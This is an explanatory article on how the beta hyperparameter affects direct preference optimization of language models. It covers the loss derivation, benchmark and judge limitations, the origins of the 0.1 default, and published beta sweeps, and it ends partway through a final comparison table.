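# How the beta parameter changes the results of direct preference optimization

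## What is beta, and what does a sweep over it measure?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, a chosen response that a person or another model preferred, and a rejected response. Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate reward model to score responses and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO does not train a separate reward model or generate new responses during training. Its one distinctive setting is beta, a positive number that the developer fixes before training starts.

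DPO is usually applied after pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In SFT, the model trains on prompts paired with good answers, and each update raises the probability of those answers. The resulting model is the SFT checkpoint. For example, in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) used 1.94 million example conversations for SFT and then 258,622 preference pairs for DPO. DPO starts with two copies of the SFT checkpoint. It trains one and keeps the other, the reference model, frozen, using it only to measure how much the trained copy has changed. Where no suitable SFT checkpoint existed, Rafailov and colleagues made one by fine-tuning a model on only the chosen responses from the preference pairs.

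### The loss and the margin

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The sum of the logarithms of those probabilities over a whole response is the response's log-probability, a negative number that usually grows more negative as the response gets longer. DPO takes the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, first under the trained model and then under the reference model. The difference between these two gaps is the margin:

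margin = (log p(chosen) − log p(rejected)) under the trained model − (log p(chosen) − log p(rejected)) under the reference model

The loss, which training tries to make small, is then

loss = −log sigmoid(beta × margin)

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The sigmoid's output is the probability, according to the model, that the chosen response beats the rejected one. Beta appears nowhere else in the formula.

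In an invented example, the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, so it favors the rejected response, with a gap of −2. After some training, the log-probabilities are −42 for the chosen response and −50 for the rejected one. The gap is now 8, and the margin is 8 − (−2) = 10. The table gives the loss on this pair at three values of beta, along with the margin at which the model would match annotators who pick the chosen response nine times out of ten. That happens when beta × margin equals log 9, or about 2.2.

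| Beta | Beta × margin | Loss at a margin of 10 | Margin that matches a 90% preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.644 | 220 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.313 | 22 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.00005 | 2.2 |

Before the first update, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693, at every beta. A margin of 10 reduces the loss to almost zero when beta is 1, but only to about 0.644 when beta is 0.01. At the lower beta, training on that pair therefore continues to increase the margin.

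The chosen response in the example became less likely during training. This can happen because the loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert points to the same drift in a training run of Olmo 1B, a small open model, where the margin widened while the log-probability of the chosen responses could still fall.

### Where beta comes from

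The formula has a derivation behind it, and beta had a meaning there before it became a multiplier. RLHF looks for the model that maximizes

average reward − beta × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, so the second term penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model, and beta scales the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues used the exact solution to this problem, in which the best model gives each response its probability under the reference model, multiplied by e^(reward/beta) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging shows that the reward equals beta times the log of the ratio between the best model's probability and the reference model's, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of choices between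 two options, the probability of preferring one response over another is the sigmoid of the difference in their rewards. The constant is the same for both responses, so it cancels, leaving sigmoid(beta × margin), where the margin is the preferred response's log ratio minus the rejected one's. The loss is the negative log of this probability.

The textbook interpretation of beta comes from the factor e^(reward/beta). When beta is large, the factor stays near 1 for every response, and the best model is much like the reference model. When beta is small, modest differences in reward produce very large differences in probability. The last column of the table shows the same relation, since the margin that fits a given preference is inversely proportional to beta. Lambert says that the model barely moves with a large beta, while with a small one it is free to deviate and can overoptimize, meaning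 it moves so far from the reference model that quality starts to fall.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) refines the derivation by treating beta as the weight on the KL penalty divided by a noise scale, which measures how erratically annotators choose. The usual derivation sets this scale to 1. If annotators are noisier than that, the same KL penalty corresponds to a smaller beta, so beta partly reflects an assumption about how noisy the data is.

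All of this holds at the optimum, but an actual run stops after a set number of updates, whether or not it has got there. Beta also multiplies the gradient that drives those updates. In a sweep at one fixed learning rate, Kruzhilov found the largest KL divergence at an intermediate beta, with smaller divergence at lower and higher values. The textbook reading is therefore a poor guide to how far a given run will move from the reference model.

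### The settings around beta

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. A batch is the group of preference pairs used for a single update, and an epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. Mahadik and colleagues trained for one epoch in batches of 128, which took roughly 2,000 updates on their main dataset. With the same batch size, one epoch took about 469 updates on the 60,000 pairs they used from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. One-epoch runs in two papers may therefore differ fourfold in their number of updates. Mahadik and colleagues also varied the learning rate within each run, raising it over the first tenth of training and then lowering it, so the rate reported in a paper is normally the peak.

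Much of this work uses the optimizer Adam, usually in a variant named AdamW, to turn gradients into parameter updates. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so the size of an update depends only weakly on the overall size of the gradient. Papers also write two of Adam's settings as beta, typically 0.9 and 0.999, but these are unrelated to the beta in the DPO loss.

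### The measuring instruments

The loss on held-out pairs is the easiest measure to compare across runs, but it is nearly useless for comparing betas because it depends on beta and the margin only through their product. A margin of 10 at a beta of 0.1 and a margin of 100 at a beta of 0.01 both give a loss of 0.313, although the second model has moved ten times as far on that pair. Kruzhilov shows runs with almost identical loss curves whose KL divergence from the reference model differs several-fold. Mahadik and colleagues tested the loss as a way to choose settings on five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They scored each choice by its regret, which is 0 for the best run in the grid and 1 for the worst. Choosing the run with the lowest held-out loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on chat quality, and at the smallest size it picked the worst run in the grid.

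Researchers therefore score the finished models on something else, most often a chat win rate. A judge, usually a stronger language model, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The judge also makes errors. Rafailov and colleagues checked GPT-4 against human raters on summaries of forum posts. Humans preferred the DPO summaries to those of a rival method 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time when its instructions simply asked for the better summary, and 54% when they also asked for concision, because under the simple instructions it liked longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. GPT-4 agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with one another, so it is usable as a judge, but changing a sentence or two in its instructions moved the win rate by seven points and reversed which method it preferred overall.

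AlpacaEval 2 is the judge-based test that DPO papers most often report in a length-adjusted form. For each of its 805 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo writes a comparison answer and then, as judge, gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily length distorts this figure. Telling the baseline model to be concise lowered its win rate against its own normal answers from 50% to 22.9%, and telling it to be detailed raised the rate to 64.3%. The paper corrects for length with a regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the answer, how hard the instruction is, and how much longer one answer is than the other. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of the win rate if the answers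 were equally long.

The correction narrowed the baseline's range to 41.9–51.6% and raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.94 to 0.98, but it did not remove the effect. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 still scored from 21.6% to 33.8% depending on whether Dubois and colleagues asked it for brevity or detail. Some of that difference may be real, since a forced short answer can be a worse one. The regression also doesn't correct for other features of style, such as lists. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the preference for long answers differs between families of judge models, so a correction calibrated on one judge may not suit another.

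Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts, most of them technical. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*) filtered them from 200,000 that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, a public site, later renamed LMArena, where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote. The judge compares each answer with one from a strong baseline, in both orders to cancel any preference for the answer it reads first, and heavy losses count for more than narrow ones. The basic win rate is not corrected for answer length, and hard technical questions are a weak test of casual conversation.

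MT-Bench is older and smaller, with 80 questions of two turns each, and its small size makes it harder to tell models apart. Li and colleagues counted how many pairs of 20 leading models each benchmark could separate with confidence, meaning that the two models' error ranges did not overlap. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the pairs, length-controlled AlpacaEval 83.2% and MT-Bench 22.6%. Neighbouring runs in a beta sweep can easily differ less than two companies' models do, so a flat line on MT-Bench is weak evidence that beta doesn't matter. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) also found that most of the judges tested favoured whichever answer came first. Mahadik and colleagues ran MT-Bench with the tested model always first and its SFT checkpoint second. If their judge has the same bias, every win rate is too high, though the ranking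 of the runs should be affected less.

An Elo rating puts many such comparisons on one scale, and the gap between two ratings converts into a probability of winning: 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)). In the 4-billion-parameter model of Mahadik and colleagues, the best combination of beta and learning rate scored 295 points above the worst, so it would win about 84.5% of direct comparisons. DPO's gain over the SFT checkpoint was 176 points, or a 73.3% win rate, and the worst combinations ended below the SFT checkpoint. Fresh human votes cost too much for routine use, so the ratings came from a tool built by Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (*JudgeArena*, 2026), which combines existing human votes with a model's judgments of the new candidate. The ratings therefore reflect the judge's preferences, and perhaps the voters' too; Dubois and colleagues suspect that visitors to voting sites reward surface features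 over accuracy. Both the answers and the verdicts involved random sampling, so repeating the evaluation on the same model can give a different rating.

An easy check on all of these measures is to score the same answers with a second judge. Mahadik and colleagues did this with one judge from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, and compared how each ranked nine combinations of beta and learning rate. On a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, agreement was between 0.90 and 0.98 for models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, but −0.27 at 0.6 billion. Rankings from sweeps on very small models may therefore reflect little more than noise in the judge's scores.

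Static benchmarks have fixed correct answers and need no judge. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage, TruthfulQA tests resistance to common misconceptions, and IFEval checks whether an answer obeys instructions about its form. They show whether DPO has damaged abilities that the model had before. They don't measure whether an answer is pleasant or useful to read, and for several of them the model doesn't write an answer, because the usual software compares the probabilities it assigns to the listed options. A run's rank on one static benchmark is also a poor guide to its rank on the others. When Mahadik and colleagues ranked their runs by seven static benchmarks, the average agreement between pairs of rankings ranged from −0.10 to 0.27 across the five model sizes, against 0.47 to 0.84 among four chat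 measures. Li and colleagues add that test questions leak into training data and that strong models all score near the top. Leakage during pretraining should matter less within a sweep, where all the runs start from the same model, but scores bunched near the top still hide differences between runs.

KL divergence is the one measure that directly tests the textbook reading. Researchers sample responses from the trained model and average how much more likely each is under that model than under the reference model. The result measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model, but a model can move the same distance and either improve or get much worse. Rafailov and colleagues summed the divergence over all the tokens of a response, while Kruzhilov reports it per token, so the two figures can differ by a factor of hundreds.

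### What makes a sweep informative

A sweep is a set of training runs that differ only in the settings under study. The simplest sweep over beta changes only beta, so it shows how one recipe responds to beta. It cannot show which beta is best, because the learning rate that suited the original beta may not suit the others, and quality may peak at the original beta for that reason alone. A better sweep varies the learning rate too. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) tests at least six betas and four learning rates in each setting. It plots quality against KL divergence, which shows how far the model moved for each gain in quality.

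The best beta should also fall between the lowest and highest values tested. Mahadik and colleagues tried betas of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 at five model sizes, and on their main dataset 0.01 gave the best result across all benchmarks combined at every size. They note that, because 0.01 was the lowest value they tested, the best beta is 0.01 or smaller, and they advise extending the range before treating such a value as an optimum.

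Two training runs with identical settings can give different results. Measuring this variation takes several runs per setting with different seeds, the numbers that fix the order of the data and other random parts of training. Error bars on a win rate usually reflect only the choice of prompts. A sweep with one seed per setting can therefore support broad trends, but not the claim that a beta of 0.02 beats 0.01 by a percentage point. Picking the best of two dozen runs and reporting its score on the same prompts used to pick it also tends to overstate its performance.

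A beta sweep should hold everything else fixed in both training and evaluation, because the SFT checkpoint, the preference data, the number of updates, the judge and the comparison model all affect the results. Mahadik and colleagues, for example, ran Arena-Hard against each model's own SFT checkpoint instead of a fixed strong baseline, so their win rates can be compared within their sweep but not with other papers' win rates.

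Few sweeps meet all of these conditions, and the obvious reason is computing time. Six betas, four learning rates and three seeds make 72 runs. Mahadik and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model took about 99 hours per run on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, so the full set would take about 7,100 hours for one small model on one dataset, before any evaluation. They tuned beta and the learning rate together but used a single training seed. Kruzhilov's main sweep used five seeds for most values of beta but only one learning rate.

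## Why did 0.1 become the usual value?

Few developers can pay for a full sweep, so most take beta from an earlier recipe and usually use 0.1. That value comes from an appendix to the first DPO paper, where Rafailov and colleagues list their default settings. The other defaults are batches of 64 preference pairs, the RMSprop optimizer, and a learning rate that rises from zero to 1e-6 over the first 150 updates.

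### The original experiments

Only one of the paper's three main experiments used just the default beta. It trained a dialogue model with 2.8 billion parameters on conversations between people and an AI assistant. For summaries of forum posts, the authors raised beta to 0.5 without giving a reason and left the other settings alone. At 0.5, the margin that matches a 90% preference is about 4.4, compared with 22 at 0.1, so the optimum is much closer to the reference model.

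The paper's best-checked result also came from summarization, the task on which Rafailov and colleagues used human raters. DPO won about 61% of comparisons with human-written summaries, while PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm traditionally used in RLHF, won 57%. The strongest evidence for DPO in 2023 therefore came from a model trained with a beta of 0.5, five times the value that later became standard. The researchers wrote that they "did not meaningfully tune" beta here, so the results might understate what DPO could do.

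They did vary beta in the third experiment. GPT-2 Large had to continue the opening words of a film review so that the review came out positive, and a sentiment classifier stood in for human annotators. The authors sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier's scores to form all six possible preference pairs per opening, 150,000 in total. They trained at betas of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. Every 100 updates they measured the average classifier score, which served as the true reward, and the KL divergence from the reference model. They plotted reward against KL divergence for DPO and several other methods, 22 runs in all. DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even against versions of PPO that trained directly on the classifier's scores.

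That result is about DPO as a method and doesn't identify a best beta, nor did the authors name one. Each point on such a frontier has the highest reward available at its own distance from the reference model, so the preferable beta depends on how far from the reference model a developer will let the trained model move. The grid was also coarse, with one value below 0.1 and none between 0.1 and 1. The task was also very different from chat. A small model wrote the continuations, and the classifier labelled every pair consistently, while human annotators disagree with one another and with themselves. If Kruzhilov is right that noisier preferences call for a smaller beta, a value chosen on these labels would be too high for human ones.

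### Zephyr, Tulu 2 and Llama 3

For some months DPO had little success outside the original paper. Lambert recalls that it took until about the fall of 2023 for people to find data and settings that worked, and he credits two models, Zephyr and Tulu 2, with opening up the field. He co-authored both papers, so his account is not independent, but the papers' dates fit it.

*Zephyr* came first, in October 2023. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for one epoch on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. They then ran DPO with a beta of 0.1 on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, all rated by GPT-4. The best-rated answer became the chosen response, and one of the other three, picked at random, became the rejected one. The peak learning rate was 5e-7, and the batch size was 32. The final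 model trained with DPO for three epochs, or roughly 6,000 updates. It scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, ahead of the 6.86 of Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with human feedback.

Tunstall and colleagues, most of them at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, tested different numbers of SFT and DPO epochs. After one epoch of DPO the model already ranked the training pairs almost perfectly, yet three epochs gave the best MT-Bench score. They report no comparison of betas and describe 0.1 only as the setting that controls deviation from the reference model. In their acknowledgements, they thank three of the DPO paper's authors for sharing insights about the method, so the value may have reached them through conversation as well as the appendix.

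Tulu 2 took its beta of 0.1 from Zephyr. In *Camels in a Changing Climate* (November 2023), Ivison, Wang and colleagues wrote that they followed Zephyr's hyperparameters and overall setup. They used the same beta, learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, and a version of the same dataset, but changed the model to Llama 2, at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They called it surprising that the settings carried over. Win rates rose by 11.2, 10.6 and 8.5 points respectively on the original AlpacaEval, which compares a model with an older OpenAI system and doesn't correct for length.

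The 7-billion-parameter model did not improve on MT-Bench, however, and scores on a multilingual question-answering test fell by 13.5 points at 13 billion parameters and 17.8 at 70 billion. Ivison and colleagues plausibly attribute the drop to training data that was mostly English, but without results for a second beta, nobody can tell whether keeping the model closer to the reference model would have prevented some of it. The largest run took about seven days on 512 cores of Google's TPU processors, so testing even four betas at that size would have taken about a month on the same hardware. The only setting that Ivison and colleagues singled out as necessary for stable training was the low learning rate.

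Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also reports a beta of 0.1, but with a learning rate of 1e-5, twenty times that of Zephyr and Tulu 2, which makes the training much more aggressive than the shared beta suggests. Meta also changed the loss by leaving out certain formatting tokens and adding a term, with a weight of 0.2, that directly rewards the model for keeping the chosen response likely. The paper doesn't give the number of optimizer steps for DPO, only that there were fewer than for SFT. We can't tell from the matching beta whether Meta copied the value or settled on it after trying others.

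| Model | Beta | Peak learning rate | Length of DPO training | Origin of the beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, 7 billion parameters (2023) | 0.1 | 5e-7 | 3 epochs | Same as the original default, no sweep reported |
| Tulu 2, 7 to 70 billion (2023) | 0.1 | 5e-7 | 3 epochs | Copied from Zephyr |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 0.1 | 1e-5 | Fewer steps than SFT | Unclear |

### From recipe to default

Tunstall and colleagues trained Zephyr with TRL, Hugging Face's open library for this kind of training. The Zephyr paper credits seven authors for TRL, six of whom were also authors of Zephyr. TRL's documentation lists defaults of 0.1 for beta and 1e-6 for the learning rate. Both values match those in the DPO paper's appendix, while Zephyr used half that learning rate. A developer can start a run by specifying only a model and a dataset, and so use a beta of 0.1 without choosing it. The documentation gives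 the standard interpretation of beta but no method for setting it.

People also use the default of 0.1 where the original reasoning doesn't apply. TRL uses the same beta setting for other losses. In IPO, which replaces DPO's sigmoid with a squared error, beta sets the target margin, and in the hinge loss it acts as the reciprocal of a margin. Anyone who switches the loss without changing beta is using 0.1 in a formula where it means something different. For LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it, TRL's documentation recommends a learning rate of about 1e-5, ten times the default, but gives no matching advice about beta.

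Hugging Face also published Zephyr's code and full settings in a public repository, the alignment-handbook, which other researchers built on. For example, *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) started from the handbook's code and searched learning rates from 3e-7 to 1e-6 for each method, a range that includes Zephyr's 5e-7. Starting from a shared recipe narrows the settings that researchers test. By 2025 some researchers regarded Zephyr's settings as the normal way to run DPO. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes its setup as the standard Hugging Face pipeline and uses a beta of 0.1, a learning rate of 5e-7 and three epochs, the same values Zephyr used twenty months earlier for a different model.

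Thinking Machines gives similar advice to users of its commercial fine-tuning service, Tinker. Its guide, *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, recommends starting with a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate between 1e-6 and 1e-5. The original DPO paper used the lower end of that learning-rate range and Llama 3 used the upper end, and the guide recommends the same starting beta for the whole range.

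### What recipes use in 2025 and 2026

The models in those early recipes are now several generations old, but their beta is still common. *AlphaToken* (2026), which studies how much each token of a response should count in training, uses a beta of 0.1 with UltraFeedback and three epochs, much as Zephyr did. It changes the learning rate between models but keeps beta the same. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) picks its learning rate from a grid, using 500 held-out examples, but fixes beta at 0.1 for both DPO and IPO. The paper's stated reason for fixing everything except the learning rate is to compare methods and models fairly. However, the comparison may still be unfair, because the same beta may suit one model or method and handicap another.

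Other recipes have moved away from 0.1, mostly to lower values. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), a study of how to select preference pairs, uses 0.01 for three of its four starting models and 0.1 for the fourth, an instruction-tuned Mistral. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which trains models on preferences that reflect differing values, uses 0.05 for almost all its runs. Mahadik and colleagues tested only values below 0.1.

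| Recipe | Models | Beta | Peak learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Finding the Sweet Spot* | Llama and Mistral, base and instruct | 0.01 (three models), 0.1 (one) | 3e-7 to 5e-7 | 1 |
| *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* | Tulu 3 SFT checkpoint, 8 billion parameters | 0.1 | 5e-7 | 3 |
| *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and 3.3 (70 billion) | 0.05, and 0.2 in one case | 2e-5 | Usually 1 |
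| *AlphaToken* | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, 3 to 9 billion | 0.1 | 1e-6 to 2e-6 | 3 |
| *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* | Up to 14 billion, with LoRA | 0.1 | 1e-4 | 1 |

Length-normalized DPO puts beta on a different scale, where it can be as high as 5, so its values don't belong in this table. The habit of tuning other things first also appears with this method. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which also made Tulu 2, the developers swept the learning rate and the number of preference pairs and kept every other hyperparameter fixed.

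### Was 0.1 copied, safe or best?

The explanation with the most direct evidence is that people copied the value from earlier work. Ivison and colleagues state that they took Zephyr's settings, the library default matches the original appendix, and later papers call the same numbers "standard". Early success explains why people copied these settings rather than others. Zephyr was a small model that beat much larger ones on a popular benchmark, and Tulu 2 then showed that the same settings worked on a model ten times the size.

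But that success came from the combination of base model, data, learning rate and beta, and nobody had measured how much beta contributed. Even the effect of DPO varied by benchmark. In the ablation by Tunstall and colleagues, one epoch of DPO raised the MT-Bench score from 6.64 to 7.00, but it raised the AlpacaEval win rate only from 85.65% to 86.07%, a gain smaller than the error margin of about 1.2 points on either figure. Later developers would have learned more about beta from one more model trained at 0.03 or 0.3 than from either result. That run would have taken two to four hours on 16 processors, which is little compute by the standards of the field.

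There is some evidence that 0.1 was a safe choice. It produced usable models from 2.8 to 70 billion parameters and at learning rates from 5e-7 to 1e-5, although Llama 3, trained at the highest of those rates, also had the help of its extra loss term. Lower values can fail. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a 70-billion-parameter model trained at 0.05 collapsed in one of the experiments, and its answers ended in counting sequences or endless repetition. The researchers raised beta to 0.2 for that case without trying 0.1, so nobody knows whether 0.1 would have been enough.

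The learning rate in that experiment was 2e-5, forty times Zephyr's. *Finding the Sweet Spot* used a beta of 0.01 at Zephyr's learning rate or slightly below it, and its Llama instruct model reached length-controlled win rates of up to about 48% on AlpacaEval 2, which a collapsed model could not do. So at the learning rates normal in 2023, beta could be set well below 0.1 without the model collapsing. A cautious default still makes sense for a library whose users may pick almost any learning rate. But it also discourages further testing, because developers who see a better chat score after training have little reason to try another beta.

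There is almost no evidence that 0.1 was the best value. The original paper, Zephyr and Tulu 2 report no comparison of 0.1 with another beta on chat quality, and the only sweep among them used film reviews and did not identify a best value. Later searches often chose other values, sometimes higher ones. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) tried 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1 on GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters, alongside several learning rates and batch sizes, and chose 0.6.

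## How much do chat win rates change with beta?

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran one of the few sweeps broad enough to show where chat quality peaks. They trained DPO at betas of 0.001, 0.003, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, the highest of which is the usual default. They tried each beta with learning rates of 5e-7, 7e-7 and 1e-6 on Llama models, and also with 3e-7 on Mistral. They left out 3e-7 on Llama because quality had already fallen steadily as the learning rate dropped from 1e-6 to 5e-7. In total, they ran DPO 18 times for each Llama setting and 24 times for Mistral.

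Three of the settings were chat. The researchers started with the base versions of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and Mistral 7B, which have only been pretrained. They fine-tuned each one on UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 example conversations, and then ran DPO for one epoch on 61,135 pairs from UltraFeedback. With 128 pairs per batch, that is about 480 updates, less than a tenth as many as Zephyr had. The researchers scored the models on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In the fourth setting, they trained the smaller Llama on 73,396 pairs to summarize forum posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with reference summaries for 500 posts.

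In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested a different range of betas while tuning ordinary DPO as a baseline for their own method. They tried 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 at a learning rate of 6e-7, then tried four other learning rates with the two best betas. They used the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. They ran SFT on the base versions, then DPO on UltraFeedback. The instruct versions, which their developers had already trained to follow instructions, served directly as the SFT checkpoints. For these, they made new pairs by having the model write six answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and scoring the answers with a reward model. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response.

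| Sweep | Starting model and task | Best beta | Learning rate of the best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | 0.05 | 7e-7 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, chat | 0.01 | 1e-6 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 0.003 | 1e-6 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Mistral 7B, chat | 0.005 | 3e-7 |
| Pan and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, chat | 0.005 | 1e-6 |
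| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, chat | 0.005 | 8e-7 |
| Pan and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, chat | 0.05 | 6e-7 |
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, chat | 0.01 | 5e-7 |

A beta of 0.1 was not the best value in any of the eight settings, and neither was any higher value that Pan and colleagues tried. Both groups tested one case, the base version of Llama 3.2 3B trained on UltraFeedback. They found best betas of 0.01 and 0.005, both at a learning rate of 1e-6, with length-controlled win rates of 11.4% and 10.5%. These results are close, given that the two groups used different SFT checkpoints.

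The exact winning values are less reliable than the general range. In the sweep by Pan and colleagues, the lowest beta tested won for both base models, so the true best may be lower still. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested betas down to 0.001, and their best betas were never at either end of the range. In their chat settings, though, the best learning rate was the highest tested for both Llama models and the lowest tested for Mistral, so a wider range of learning rates might have changed the best beta.

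The best few settings also scored almost the same. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the best DPO run had a length-controlled win rate of 26.8%, and the three best runs averaged 26.2%. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 11.4% and 11.2%. With gaps this small, a different setting could easily come out best if the sweep were repeated.

The two studies are also not fully independent. Both used UltraChat, UltraFeedback and AlpacaEval 2, and both drew on SimPO, a rival method published by Meng, Xia and Chen in 2024 that drops the reference model and divides log-probabilities by response length. Pan and colleagues considered the SimPO paper when choosing their search ranges, and Gorbatovski and colleagues followed its training and evaluation framework, along with Zephyr's. The studies' agreement is therefore good evidence about one popular recipe, tested with a few starting models.

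### What the higher betas scored

*LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for ordinary DPO at five fixed betas, which show how much performance a developer loses by not choosing the best one. The paper proposes a method that adjusts beta during training, and it includes these runs to show how sensitive ordinary DPO is to the choice.

The experiments used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on UltraChat. It was then trained with DPO for one epoch on UltraFeedback, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 5e-7 throughout. The SFT checkpoint had a length-controlled win rate of 6.8% and a raw win rate of 3.7%.

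| Beta | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Gain over the SFT checkpoint (points) | Approximate standard error (points) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2 | 12.4 | 1.4 | 17.7 |
| 0.05 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| 0.3 | 8.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| 0.8 | 6.6 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 3.9 |

Raising beta from 0.01 to the default of 0.1 cut the win rate by more than half. The improvement over the SFT checkpoint at 0.1 was about 15% of the improvement at 0.01. At 0.8, the model scored about the same as the SFT checkpoint.

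AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts. If each one counted as a plain win or loss, the standard error of a win rate p would be the square root of p(1 − p)/805, or about 1.4 points at a win rate of 19.2%. The standard error of the difference between two runs is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is about 1.8 points for the runs at beta = 0.01 and beta = 0.05. A common rule of thumb is to believe a difference once it exceeds twice its standard error. The difference here is 8.8 points, about five times its standard error.

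None of the other differences between adjacent rows passes that test. The win rate fell by 1.7 points from a beta of 0.05 to 0.1, by 0.4 from 0.1 to 0.3, and by 1.7 from 0.3 to 0.8, with a standard error of 1.3 to 1.5 points for each difference. The total fall from 0.05 to 0.8 does pass, at 3.8 points with a standard error of 1.4. The evidence therefore supports a steep drop between 0.01 and 0.05 followed by a slow decline, but doesn't establish the order of neighbouring values from 0.05 up.

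The formula overestimates the error because the judge's probabilities vary less than plain wins and losses would. Gorbatovski and colleagues report errors of about 0.5 points on a length-controlled win rate of 10.3% and 0.8 points on one of 28.2%, roughly half of what the formula gives. With errors of that size, DPO's 1.9-point gain at a beta of 0.1 is probably real, though small.

Neither calculation accounts for variation between training runs, and Qu and colleagues list only one score per beta. Changing the random seed could easily reorder the scores at 0.1 and 0.3, but its effect would have to be very large to produce a gap of 8.8 points.

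### Why the win rate falls towards the SFT checkpoint

Qu and colleagues explain this sensitivity with a factor they call the learning signal. In the gradient of the DPO loss, each pair has a weight of sigmoid(−beta × margin), which is one minus the model's predicted probability that the chosen response wins. The weight starts at 0.5 for every pair and shrinks as the margin grows. At a margin of 10, the weight is about 0.48 for a beta of 0.01, 0.27 for a beta of 0.1, and 0.0003 for a beta of 0.8.

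At a high beta, a modest change to the model satisfies the loss on a pair, and that pair has little influence afterwards. The model therefore ends up near the SFT checkpoint, with a similar score. Qu and colleagues tracked the signal during training at different fixed betas, on a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that it followed markedly different paths. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that the signal caused the differences in win rate.

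If a high beta leaves the model mostly unchanged, the win rate lost by using one depends on how much DPO could have improved the model. The table compares the length-controlled win rates of SFT checkpoints with those of the best DPO runs that started from them.

| Sweep | Starting model | SFT checkpoint (%) | Best DPO run (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 6.1 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
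| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 18.6 | 24.8 | 6.2 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 5.0 | 11.4 | 6.4 |
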